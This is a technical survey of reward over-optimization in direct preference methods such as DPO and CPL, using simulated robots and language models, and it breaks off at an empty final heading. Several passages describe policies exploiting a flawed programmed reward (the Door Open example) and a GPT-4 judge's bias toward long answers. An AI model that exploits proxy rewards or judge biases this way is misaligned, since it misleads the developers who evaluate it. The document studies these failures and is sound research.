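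The theorem is about learning from an expert's demonstrations, so it doesn't apply directly to DPO. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation avoids the problem when the expert's trajectories are spread out enough, so it may help that preference data also contain worse behaviour. More complicated policies, such as diffusion policies or ones that commit to several actions at a time, can also escape the result. But imitation starts from small errors, whereas the DPO policy, with a mean of −0.12, is already more than four standard deviations from the reference on the first step.

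### A label on a segment does not say which step earned it

Suppose a robot knocks over a cup and then sets a plate down perfectly, and a labeller prefers this to a segment where it drops the plate. The label compares the segments' total rewards, so it fits rewards of −1 for the knock and +3 for the plate just as well as +1 for each. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with five-step segments that have equal totals but very different values at each step. DPO's gradient gives every action in the chosen segment the same weight, so training on this label makes knocking over the cup more likely.

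Taranovic and colleagues think the main harm comes from training a reward or advantage model on whole segments and then querying it one step at a time. They say that DPO and similar methods implicitly avoid this because they have no such model. This seems to give DPO too much credit. Its policy still chooses actions one step at a time, and each step's log-ratio is an implied advantage that the labels constrain only through the sum over a segment.

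Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons among all possible segments would resolve the ambiguity and recover the correct advantage of every action, provided that people's preferences follow advantage. The proof relies on the policy's probabilities summing to one in every state, which rules out shifting credit freely between steps. The guarantee does not hold for a few thousand segments.

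Comparing segments also removes some of the balance in the worked example, where both torques belonged to the same state. Wu and colleagues note that two trajectories from a common start soon diverge, and each later state belongs to only one of them. In a state that only the rejected segment visited, no chosen action pulls the mean back, so the loss falls if the mean moves away from the rejected action in any direction.

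Summing over steps does restrain the runaway in one respect. If all 64 steps of a segment repeated the comparison of 0.2 with 0.4, the margin would be $128(0.3-\mu)$, and a margin of 10 would require the mean to move by 0.08 instead of 5. But this depends on the settings. In their robot-arm experiments, Hejna and colleagues used 64-step segments and a Gaussian with fixed variance, and they took the log-probability to be minus the squared distance, multiplied by 0.1. With those choices the margin for the same 64 steps would be $2.56(0.3-\mu)$, about what a single step gives in the worked example. (This leaves out an adjustment to their loss that reduces the weight on rejected segments.)

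### Luck, and the policy that produced the data

When a language model adds a token, the next state is simply the old text plus that token. A robot's next state also depends on friction, sensor noise and other things outside its control. Summing the advantage formula over a complete trajectory gives

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_1) + \sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

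where $A$ is the advantage. The last sum is luck: how much better each next state turned out than the action made likely. If labellers judge by results, their labels reflect skill and luck together, while DPO's margin contains only the policy's choices and has to explain both with them.

Luck averages out over repeated labels. Suppose placing a cup carefully works 90% of the time and flicking it into place works 10% of the time. If each is tried once, there is an 81% chance that only the careful placement succeeds and a 1% chance that only the flick does. Among trials where only one succeeds, about one label in 82 would favour the flick. Labels favouring careful placement would outweigh it if the dataset compared the same two actions repeatedly.

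Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe a related error that doesn't average out, which they call likelihood mismatch. The outcome of an action depends on which policy chooses the actions that follow. In their example, a weak policy does better by going through state $s_2$, which earns it a reward of 10, while the optimal policy does better through state $s_1$, which earns it 20. For instance, $s_1$ might be a grip that works only with a steady hand. Data from both policies therefore contain contradictory preferences. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced which segment treats them all as coming from the optimal policy, attributes the contradiction to randomness in the environment, and can conclude that $s_2$ is better. More data from the weak policy strengthen this wrong conclusion.

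The log-probability of an action under the optimal policy measures how good the action is if optimal behaviour follows. Cho and colleagues instead score an action by its regret, the difference between the return the optimal policy would expect from that state and the return the policy that generated the data went on to achieve. They prove that the two scores differ by a discounted sum of KL divergences between the two policies over the rest of the run. Without that correction, a segment from a poor policy gets credit or blame as if optimal behaviour had followed it.

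The argument assumes that preferences follow regret. Cho and colleagues made this true in their experiments by computing the labels from a trained expert's value estimates. But a person watching a short clip sees what happened and may know nothing about the policy behind it. The mismatch should also be smaller when all the data come from one source. If the reference policy generated both segments in every pair, their corrected loss reduces to DPO's. Robot datasets often don't meet this condition, because they pool runs from several policies of different quality.

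## What have experiments with simulated robots found?

In a simulator, a program computes the true reward, so researchers can check whether a policy trained on preferences does the task. The most useful comparison is with plain imitation, which copies recorded behaviour and never pushes the policy away from anything. If a preference-trained policy does worse than imitation, the extra training probably did harm. Direct methods like DPO beat imitation when labels were accurate and plentiful, but often did worse than imitation when labels were few or wrong.

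### A loss for segments, with a brake

Most of these experiments use Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), the method that Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its main version resembles the multi-step form of DPO but has no reference policy. The loss for one pair of segments is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\text{chosen}}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;-\;\lambda\,\alpha\sum_{\text{rejected}}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

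Here $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO, and $\lambda$ weights the rejected segment. The general form also discounts later steps, but the experiments used no discounting. Hejna and colleagues warn that with $\lambda = 1$, CPL has the same null-space problem as DPO, so some of the policies that minimise the loss mostly take actions that are not in the data.

Their remedy is to set $\lambda$ below 1, usually to 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, lowering the log-probability of both segments by 10 reduces the quantity inside the brackets by 0.5, which raises the loss. The same change would have no effect if $\lambda$ were 1. When two comparisons have the same unregularised loss, the regularised loss is lower for the one whose actions the policy makes more likely.

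The single-joint example shows what this brake does to a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. The labeller preferred a torque of 0.2 to one of 0.4. Apart from constants, the bracket is now proportional to

$$-(0.2-\mu)^2+\lambda(0.4-\mu)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is a straight line, and the mean $\mu$ falls forever. With any smaller $\lambda$ it has a peak at $\mu = (0.2-0.4\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, so the mean stops there even though the label is hard. That peak is below 0.2, at 0.13 for $\lambda = 0.25$, 0 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and −0.4 for $\lambda = 0.75$. If 0.2 is the best torque, as it was in the example with a true reward, the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ takes the policy to a torque exactly as bad as the rejected one.

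In states that only the rejected segment visited, no chosen action offsets the push away from the rejected one. A real network shares parameters between states, however, so chosen actions in similar states may limit how far the policy's mean action moves.

Hejna and colleagues adapted $\lambda$ from DPPO, the method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Cho and colleagues summarise DPPO as scoring an action by its distance from the policy's action instead of by its log-probability. Log-probabilities under a fixed-spread Gaussian depend on the squared distance, and the difference between two squared distances can grow without limit, whereas the difference between two plain distances can't exceed the gap between the two actions, here 0.2. With plain distances and a policy without noise, any $\lambda$ below 1 puts the optimum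 exactly at the chosen torque.

### CPL against imitation on a robot arm

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open doors and press buttons. For each task they trained a policy, aiming for roughly 50% success and getting between 16% and 60%. They recorded 2,500 runs of each policy with added noise and cut 64-step segments from the runs. Instead of asking people to compare segments, they trained an expert policy to 100% success and used its value estimates to calculate which of two segments was closer to optimal.

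One dataset had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and the other had 20,000 segments, each in only one comparison. The baselines included a policy trained to imitate all the segments and then only the chosen ones, and P-IQL, which learns a reward model from the labels and then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Data and what the policy sees | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
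|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, robot state | 51.3% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| 20,000 segments, robot state | 51.4% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| 2,500 segments, camera images | 53.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| 20,000 segments, camera images | 53.9% | 64.9% | 65.4% |

CPL also consistently beat a policy that imitated only the best 5% or 10% of runs, ranked by true reward, so it did more than find and copy good behaviour. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, did not consistently beat CPL even with 3.84 million extra steps of experience, and it was very sensitive to the strength of its KL penalty.

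These results are good for a direct method, but the conditions suited one. The labels came from the preference model that CPL assumes. Training began with imitation, which took 200,000 of the 500,000 steps in the runs without images, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) helped every method. The runs also used CPL's conservative regularizer, which is controlled by $\lambda$. On one task, Drawer Open, CPL did fairly well at every value of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ tried, and better tuning, particularly of $\lambda$, would have improved the main results.

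Hejna and colleagues also reported peak scores. They evaluated each policy every few thousand steps, smoothed the success rate over eight evaluations, averaged it over random seeds and took the highest point. They explain that supervised methods like CPL easily overfit, so reporting scores after a fixed amount of training would put those methods at a disadvantage. Reporting the peak is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it assumes that someone can stop training before the overfitting starts. A developer without a simulator would have to decide when to stop without seeing the true success rate.

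More comparisons per segment helped CPL on every task except Plate Slide. On Door Open, they raised the training loss of P-IQL's separate reward model from near zero with two comparisons per segment to about 0.16 with sixteen. With sparse labels, the separate reward model also became almost certain about nearly every training pair, as the theory predicts.

Results with real human labels were less consistent. Hejna and colleagues used existing preferences on two simulated walking robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so they first trained a model to predict the labeller's choice between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 for P-IQL on one Hopper dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one Walker dataset. They suspect that the Walker labels don't fit CPL's preference model, because a single person produced them by following rules planned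 in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### When CPL falls below imitation

Two later studies ran CPL as a baseline and found it much weaker. Cho and colleagues used the same six tasks and a similar procedure. Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), corrects the loss for the policy that produced each segment. Some of their datasets came from one policy, and others combined runs from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The table again averages over the six tasks.

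| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, all pairs compared | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| One policy, one comparison per segment | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Two policies, all pairs compared | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Two policies, one comparison per segment | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

CPL did worse than imitation in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. The worst case was Bin Picking with two policies and all pairs compared, where imitation succeeded 18.5% of the time and CPL 1.2%. These are peak scores, so CPL did worse even when each method was measured at its best point in training.

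Cho and colleagues' absolute numbers can't be compared with those of Hejna and colleagues. Imitation on Button Press, for instance, succeeded 64% to 72% of the time in Cho's study and about 22% in Hejna's, so the data must differ a good deal. Cho and colleagues also say that their labels may be noisier. Hejna and colleagues trained their expert's value estimates on the recorded runs as well as the expert's own, and Cho and colleagues skipped this step.

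They attribute CPL's weakness to its treating every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. If that were the main cause, CPL should fall further behind imitation when the data come from two policies instead of one. But with all pairs compared, the gap grows only from 7.5 points to 8.6, and with one comparison per segment it shrinks from 4.3 to 3.6. Something else must account for most of the loss, and noisier labels are an obvious candidate.

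PPL learned from the same labels and beat imitation comfortably on average, so the labels contained useful information. On the one-policy data, however, knowing the source policy may not explain PPL's advantage. When Cho and colleagues withheld the true policies and treated each segment as coming from a policy certain to take the recorded actions, performance dropped only slightly on those data, though it dropped substantially on two-policy data. PPL's extra term also changes how much weight later steps in a segment get, which may have helped by itself.

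Taranovic and colleagues recorded equal amounts of data from four policies, ranging from poor to good, on ten Meta-World tasks. They used the best policy's log-probabilities to label the comparisons. To vary the number of labels, they trained each method on either 50 or 500 comparisons, with ten random seeds and the same peak scoring. Preference Transformer, another baseline, learns a separate reward with a transformer network.

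| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

CPL's return was lower than imitation's on seven of the ten tasks with 50 comparisons, but higher on eight with 500. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because a network can fit 50 labels in many different ways. Most of the gaps at 50 comparisons are within the margins of error, though, so the average across tasks is better evidence than any single task. On four walking and running tasks, adding labels helped less, and CPL's return was still lower than imitation's on three of them with 500 comparisons.

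The same study collected human preferences for two tasks. Ten people each labelled 50 pairs per task, and each training run used one person's labels. CPL succeeded 47.5% of the time on Button Press, compared with 44.7% for imitation. On Door Open, CPL succeeded 55.6% of the time and imitation 73.6%, a gap well outside the margins of error. P-IQL also did worse than imitation on Door Open, at 64.0%, so learning a separate reward did not prevent the problem.

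Taranovic and colleagues propose PAWS, which trains a model of each segment's total advantage, $A(\tau)$, and then trains the policy to imitate every segment with a weight proportional to $e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$. Here $\lambda$ is a temperature, not CPL's weight. Because all the weights are positive, PAWS never pushes the policy away from a recorded action. It pulls the mean of a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread towards a weighted average of the recorded actions, so in the single-joint example the mean would stay between 0.2 and 0.4.

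When Taranovic and colleagues weighted each step by its own estimated advantage instead of the segment's total, PAWS's success rate with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to between 63% and 67%, about the same as CPL's. Those weights were also positive, so positive weights alone probably don't explain PAWS's lead over CPL. Splitting a segment-level judgement into step-level weights seems to reduce success considerably by itself. The researchers note that their data favour whole-segment weights, because each segment comes from a single policy and is fairly consistent in quality.

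They also ran DPPO, which uses a bounded score. It did worse than every other baseline on every task, with 9% success on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side from 500 comparisons. Bounding the score is of little use if the policy doesn't have enough data to learn the task, and they point out that DPPO relies on a large set of unlabelled trajectories, which their experiments did not provide.

### Flipped labels and the three-legged ant

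Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, tested DPO itself and controlled how many labels were wrong. They used Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, to imitate the usual situation with language models, where a capable model has to adopt a new style. They first trained a policy to walk forwards, then changed the reward to heavily penalise using the fourth leg. Under the new reward, the original policy scores 1,700, while a target policy trained on that reward scores 3,900.

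The preference data contained 1,280 pairs of 1,000-step trajectories, and both trajectories in a pair started from the same state. In the clean dataset, one trajectory came from the original policy and the other from the target policy. A simulated Bradley-Terry judge chose between them based on total true reward. If it used the raw totals, a typical gap of about 2,200 would make it almost certain to choose the trajectory with the higher reward, so these would be hard labels in practice. In the noisy datasets, Alfano and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels. In a mixed dataset, they picked the source of each trajectory at random, so about half the pairs compared two trajectories from the same policy.

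Each method was tuned separately for each dataset, and the reported results are for its best setting, averaged over 25 training runs. DPO and IPO were trained for two passes through the data after ten passes of imitation learning.

| Method | Clean | Mixed | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of chosen trajectories | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
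| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| LPO | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
| Loss found by search on 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

On clean labels, DPO closed 83% of the gap between the original policy's score and the target's, and imitation closed 72%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO scored below the original policy, while imitation still scored above it. CPO, which adds an imitation term to a DPO-like loss without a reference policy, was almost as robust to the flipped labels as imitation. Despite its finite target, IPO had the second-lowest score in the table with 30% flipped, above only SimPO.

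SimPO's collapse is the clearest sign of out-of-distribution behaviour in these experiments. SimPO drops the reference policy and trains the policy towards a fixed gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected trajectories. The resulting policy averages −3,828, while the two policies that produced the data average 1,700 and 3,900, so it must be doing something that neither of them did. It is less clear how training led to this, because the paper says in one place that SimPO began with ten passes of imitation and in another that it had no such step.

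DPO's gradient weight helps to explain why flipped labels harm it so much. Suppose the policy has learned to prefer the target's gait with a margin of 2 on every pair. A correctly labelled pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, and a flipped pair has a weight of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If 30% of labels are flipped, the flipped pairs supply 76% of the total weight. If the policy can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the others, they just pull its margin back towards 0.85, the correct value for a 70% preference. If it can distinguish them, it can memorise them and learn to imitate the wrong gait in some situations.

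Alfano and colleagues also searched for better losses automatically. They represented the loss as a small neural network, trained a policy with each of many random variations, and adjusted the loss towards the variations that produced the highest true reward. The loss found on the noisiest data reverses DPO's weighting. When the policy disagrees with a label, only the imitation term has much effect, and the preference term grows stronger as the policy agrees more. With 30% of labels flipped, training with this loss gave a score of 3,417, more than twice DPO's. But a developer who has only preferences couldn't run this search, because it requires the true reward.

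One of their findings seems to contradict the worry about unlimited margins. Losses that kept widening the margin after the chosen trajectory had become the more likely one tended to do better. LPO maximises a weighted difference between the two log-probabilities, so its push never weakens as the margin grows, and it beat DPO on all four datasets (narrowly with 30% flipped). This is less risky than it sounds if the chosen trajectory has the larger weight, because a Gaussian policy then has a finite best mean, as it does under CPL with $\lambda$ below 1.

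The ant task is also easier than most preference learning. Some of the losses found by search worked well on the ant but poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect the reason is that the ant data cover the relevant states and actions well, whereas language data are sparse and leave more room for over-optimization. If so, we learn more from the experiment about wrong labels than about missing comparisons, which could do more harm in other tasks.

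### A bad programmed reward or a bad implied one?

In simulators, a policy can also fail because the programmed reward is wrong. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, with every dataset, PPL beat P-IQL on Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open but lost to it on Door Open (for example, 39.3% against 47.7% with one policy and all pairs compared). It would be useful to know whether a wrong reward explains the Door Open result.

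The labels came from the value estimates of an expert trained on a hand-written reward. If this reward gave generous credit for touching the handle, the labels might favour segments in which the robot touches the handle but never pulls it. A policy that fitted those labels perfectly would earn a good programmed reward and leave the door shut. It would be exploiting the hand-written reward, and DPO's implicit reward would have reproduced the labels accurately.

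If the error is instead in the implicit reward, the labels are sound and the policy ranks the recorded segments correctly, but it overrates some action that nobody compared. The programmed reward would then be low along with the success rate. Checking both numbers can therefore distinguish the two faults, whereas a low success rate alone could result from either.

The expert opened the door every time, so maximising the hand-written reward leads to success. At most, the reward misranks poorer attempts. P-IQL learned from the same labels as PPL and CPL, so bad labels could have held all three back, but they don't by themselves explain why the two direct methods did worse than P-IQL.

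### Nobody has plotted the implied reward against the true one

None of these experiments measures overestimation directly, and their final or peak scores don't show whether the true return fell while the training loss kept improving. Measuring it would require running the trained policy, adding up $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over each rollout, and comparing the total with the true return as training proceeds, all of which can be done in a simulator. (For CPL, which has no reference policy, the sum would be of $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$.) The studies instead report symptoms: success rates below those of imitation learning, returns below the starting policy's, and behaviour far worse than anything in the data. Wu and colleagues describe another symptom, implausible actions, in robot policies based on flow matching.

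Each symptom has other possible causes, such as compounding errors, poor credit assignment within segments or noisy labels. SimPO's collapse is hard to explain without a large error on unfamiliar actions, but even in that case nobody checked what reward the policy implied for those actions.

Taranovic and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement. They tested whether a trained policy's probabilities rank recorded segments in the same order as the expert's do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rank correlation averaged 0.22 for policies trained with whole-segment weights and 0.05 for those trained with single-step weights. Both kinds were trained by weighted imitation, not DPO. The test also used only recorded segments, so it does not cover the actions where overestimation should be worst. Still, 0.22 is low for policies that succeeded at about 78% of their attempts.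 A policy can evidently do a task well while its probabilities are a poor guide to which behaviour is better, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the implied reward is right.

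## How large is the effect in language models, and does a separate reward model avoid it?

Researchers have measured over-optimization in language models by plotting the quality of a policy's responses against its KL divergence from the reference policy. With DPO, quality usually rises and then falls, often within a single pass through the data. Quality also rises and then falls for policies trained with a separate reward model, but in most comparisons it reaches a higher peak.

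### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of the effect in DPO in 2024. They used three Pythia language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to summarise from examples. Each run then made one pass over the pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC at one of seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

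A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference, so the seven settings trace a curve of win rate against KL divergence. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Within a single run, policies with a small $\beta$ usually wrote their best summaries after the first quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The decline therefore doesn't require repeated training on the same pairs. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run is weak evidence. But the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes, and it also appeared in a newer model, Gemma2-2b, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

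The smallest model did worst. At the same settings, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline in quality.

To summarise the curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning against separate reward models:

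$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

In the original version, $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where $d$ is 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value there. A policy whose true reward peaked at a KL divergence of 10 would be no better than its starting model at a KL divergence of 74.

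With win rates in place of true reward, this formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. If the quadratic in $d$ starts at zero, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence at the peak, or 40 in the same example. The data therefore support the finding that quality rises and then falls more firmly than they support any estimate of how fast it falls after the peak.

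The usual training statistics do not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a policy's win rate and its preference accuracy, which is how often its implicit reward ranks a pair correctly. Training loss predicted win rate no better. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. These results would be expected if the damage is mostly to responses outside the training pairs.

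Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a reason why a small $\beta$ makes errors on unfamiliar text worse. A language model writes one token at a time, and its implied value for a partial response depends on what could come next:

$$V = \beta\ln\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,e^{q(v)/\beta}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the implied value of adding token $v$ and continuing well. When $\beta$ is small, $V$ is close to the largest $q$ of any token, even if that value is badly wrong. Suppose the reference model gives ten next tokens equal probability and all ten are equally good, but the policy overrates one of them by 1. This raises $V$ by 0.16 at $\beta = 1$ and by 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$. The error makes every earlier choice that leads to this point look better than it is. They did not test this interpretation of DPO training separately.

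### Responses grow longer

Length is the easiest symptom to see. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Chosen responses were on average 8% longer than rejected ones in the summaries and 5% longer in the dialogues. Yet the DPO-trained policies wrote responses about twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected ones, well outside the usual range of the data. A smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

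They then compared the implicit reward with response length. Length explained little or none of the variation in the implicit reward on the dataset's responses, but 30% to 46% on the policies' own responses. This is unusually direct evidence that an implicit reward can work well on the dataset's pairs and differently on other responses.

However, part of this correlation may come from how implicit reward is calculated. The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. When the policy generated the response, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer responses tend to have higher implicit reward even if the policy has no preference for length. This effect doesn't explain why the responses became longer.

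Length also complicates quality measurements, because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers. On the dialogue data, DPO's win rate was highest within the first 10% of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Park and colleagues think that the policy quickly exploited the judge's bias and then failed to learn subtler qualities. Rafailov and colleagues still found a hump after adding a length penalty, so this can't fully explain it. In their regressions, the implicit reward depended more strongly on length in smaller models and in policies that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to move from the reference, relies on simple features first.

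### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the summarisation test on Llama-3.2-3B in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. In the earlier Pythia experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the policies, so a falling win rate could partly reflect disagreement between the two. Nguyen and colleagues removed this possibility by using a single "gold" reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the summaries.

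The hump still appeared at $\beta = 0.01$, where DPO and most of the modified versions tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Pipano and colleagues reported a consistent result in 2026 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose win rate fell with each further pass over the data.

Both studies found the decline at a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's original default. A $\beta$ this low lets the policy move far from the reference model. Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Over-optimization was milder in the larger Pythia models, but neither study tested whether that trend continues in today's largest models.

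### Separate reward models have a limit too

Gao and colleagues had already found the same hump with separate reward models. They also varied the size of the policy while keeping the reward model fixed. Larger policies performed better overall but gained less from the optimisation. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same for large and small policies, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. The fitted curve did change smoothly and predictably with the size of the reward model.

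In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so the milder decline in larger Pythia models may come from a better implied reward rather than from better text generation.

A KL penalty can keep a policy from diverging too far. In their reinforcement learning runs, however, it raised the reward model's score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score.

How far is too far should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

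$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million can support 5.4. The largest useful divergence rises from about 7.6 to 14.5.

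They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound holds for any policy that learns from the comparisons, so in this model DPO and two-stage training have the same upper limit. They differ in how well a developer can stop near the useful divergence. For 92,000 pairs, the formula gives a useful divergence of about 12, whereas two DPO-trained summarisers in Song and colleagues' experiments had divergences of 45 and 69. These numbers are only suggestive, because real responses resemble one another, so a label on one gives information about others.

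### Which reward ranks unfamiliar responses better?

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preference data. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained each on one of three datasets, and tested how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher.

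On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90%. The gap was modest, though. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average under such shifts, and by 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse in separate tests where only the prompts or only the responses were unfamiliar.

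A few points of ranking accuracy might not matter, since accuracy had little to do with win rates in the Pythia experiments. But the two rewards were also compared by using each to train a policy. In each run, a DPO-trained Gemma-2B generated new responses, one of the rewards labeled them, and DPO was run again on the labeled responses. The starting model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, adjusted for length. After two rounds, the policy trained on the explicit reward's labels won 13.9%, and the policy trained on the implicit reward's labels won 11.1%.

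This advantage doesn't make explicit rewards reliable on unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the responses that a policy generated during reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They called a response supported if each of its tokens was one that could follow the preceding text in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, but on only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

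### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with two-stage training that uses PPO. They prove that every policy PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached this way.

Fisch and colleagues found that the DPO loss can be at its lowest while the policy puts most of its probability on a response that nobody compared. PPO can't reach such a policy if the reference policy never gives that response, because the ideal PPO solution only multiplies reference probabilities. Real language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the difference between DPO and PPO is a matter of degree. The theorem also implies that any policy PPO finds by exploiting a faulty reward model is a solution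 for DPO as well.

In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and the separate reward model overrated some responses that the preference pairs did not cover. DPO training raised the probability of one such response from 11% to 23%. PPO kept these responses unlikely despite the reward model's mistakes, and Xu and colleagues credit its KL penalty for this.

They then trained Llama-2-7B to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing safety-trained model.

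| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, four rounds on the model's own responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The starting model had learned from a dataset unlike the preference pairs, and extra supervised training on safe responses from the preference dataset closed part of the gap. Training DPO on the model's own responses, labeled by a learned reward model, made it as safe as PPO, though much less helpful. The gap was smaller on general dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

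The most extreme result came from competitive programming. PPO raised the share of problems solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 15.2% to 22.4%. DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, reduced it to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This looks like a severe case of probability moving to responses outside the preference pairs. But PPO's reward here came from real test results, so we can't infer from this comparison how PPO would do with a learned reward model.

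PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems of another programming benchmark, a basic version reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. One of these changes gradually moved the reference policy towards the trained one. This loosens the KL penalty, so PPO's strong result on that task did not come from a stricter penalty.

Later results partly support this ranking. Song and colleagues report that even their improved version of DPO won less often on the Reddit summaries than PPO had in earlier work. But in the GPT-2 experiments of Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), the better method depended on which was weaker, the policy or the reward model.

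### The same loss with fresh responses

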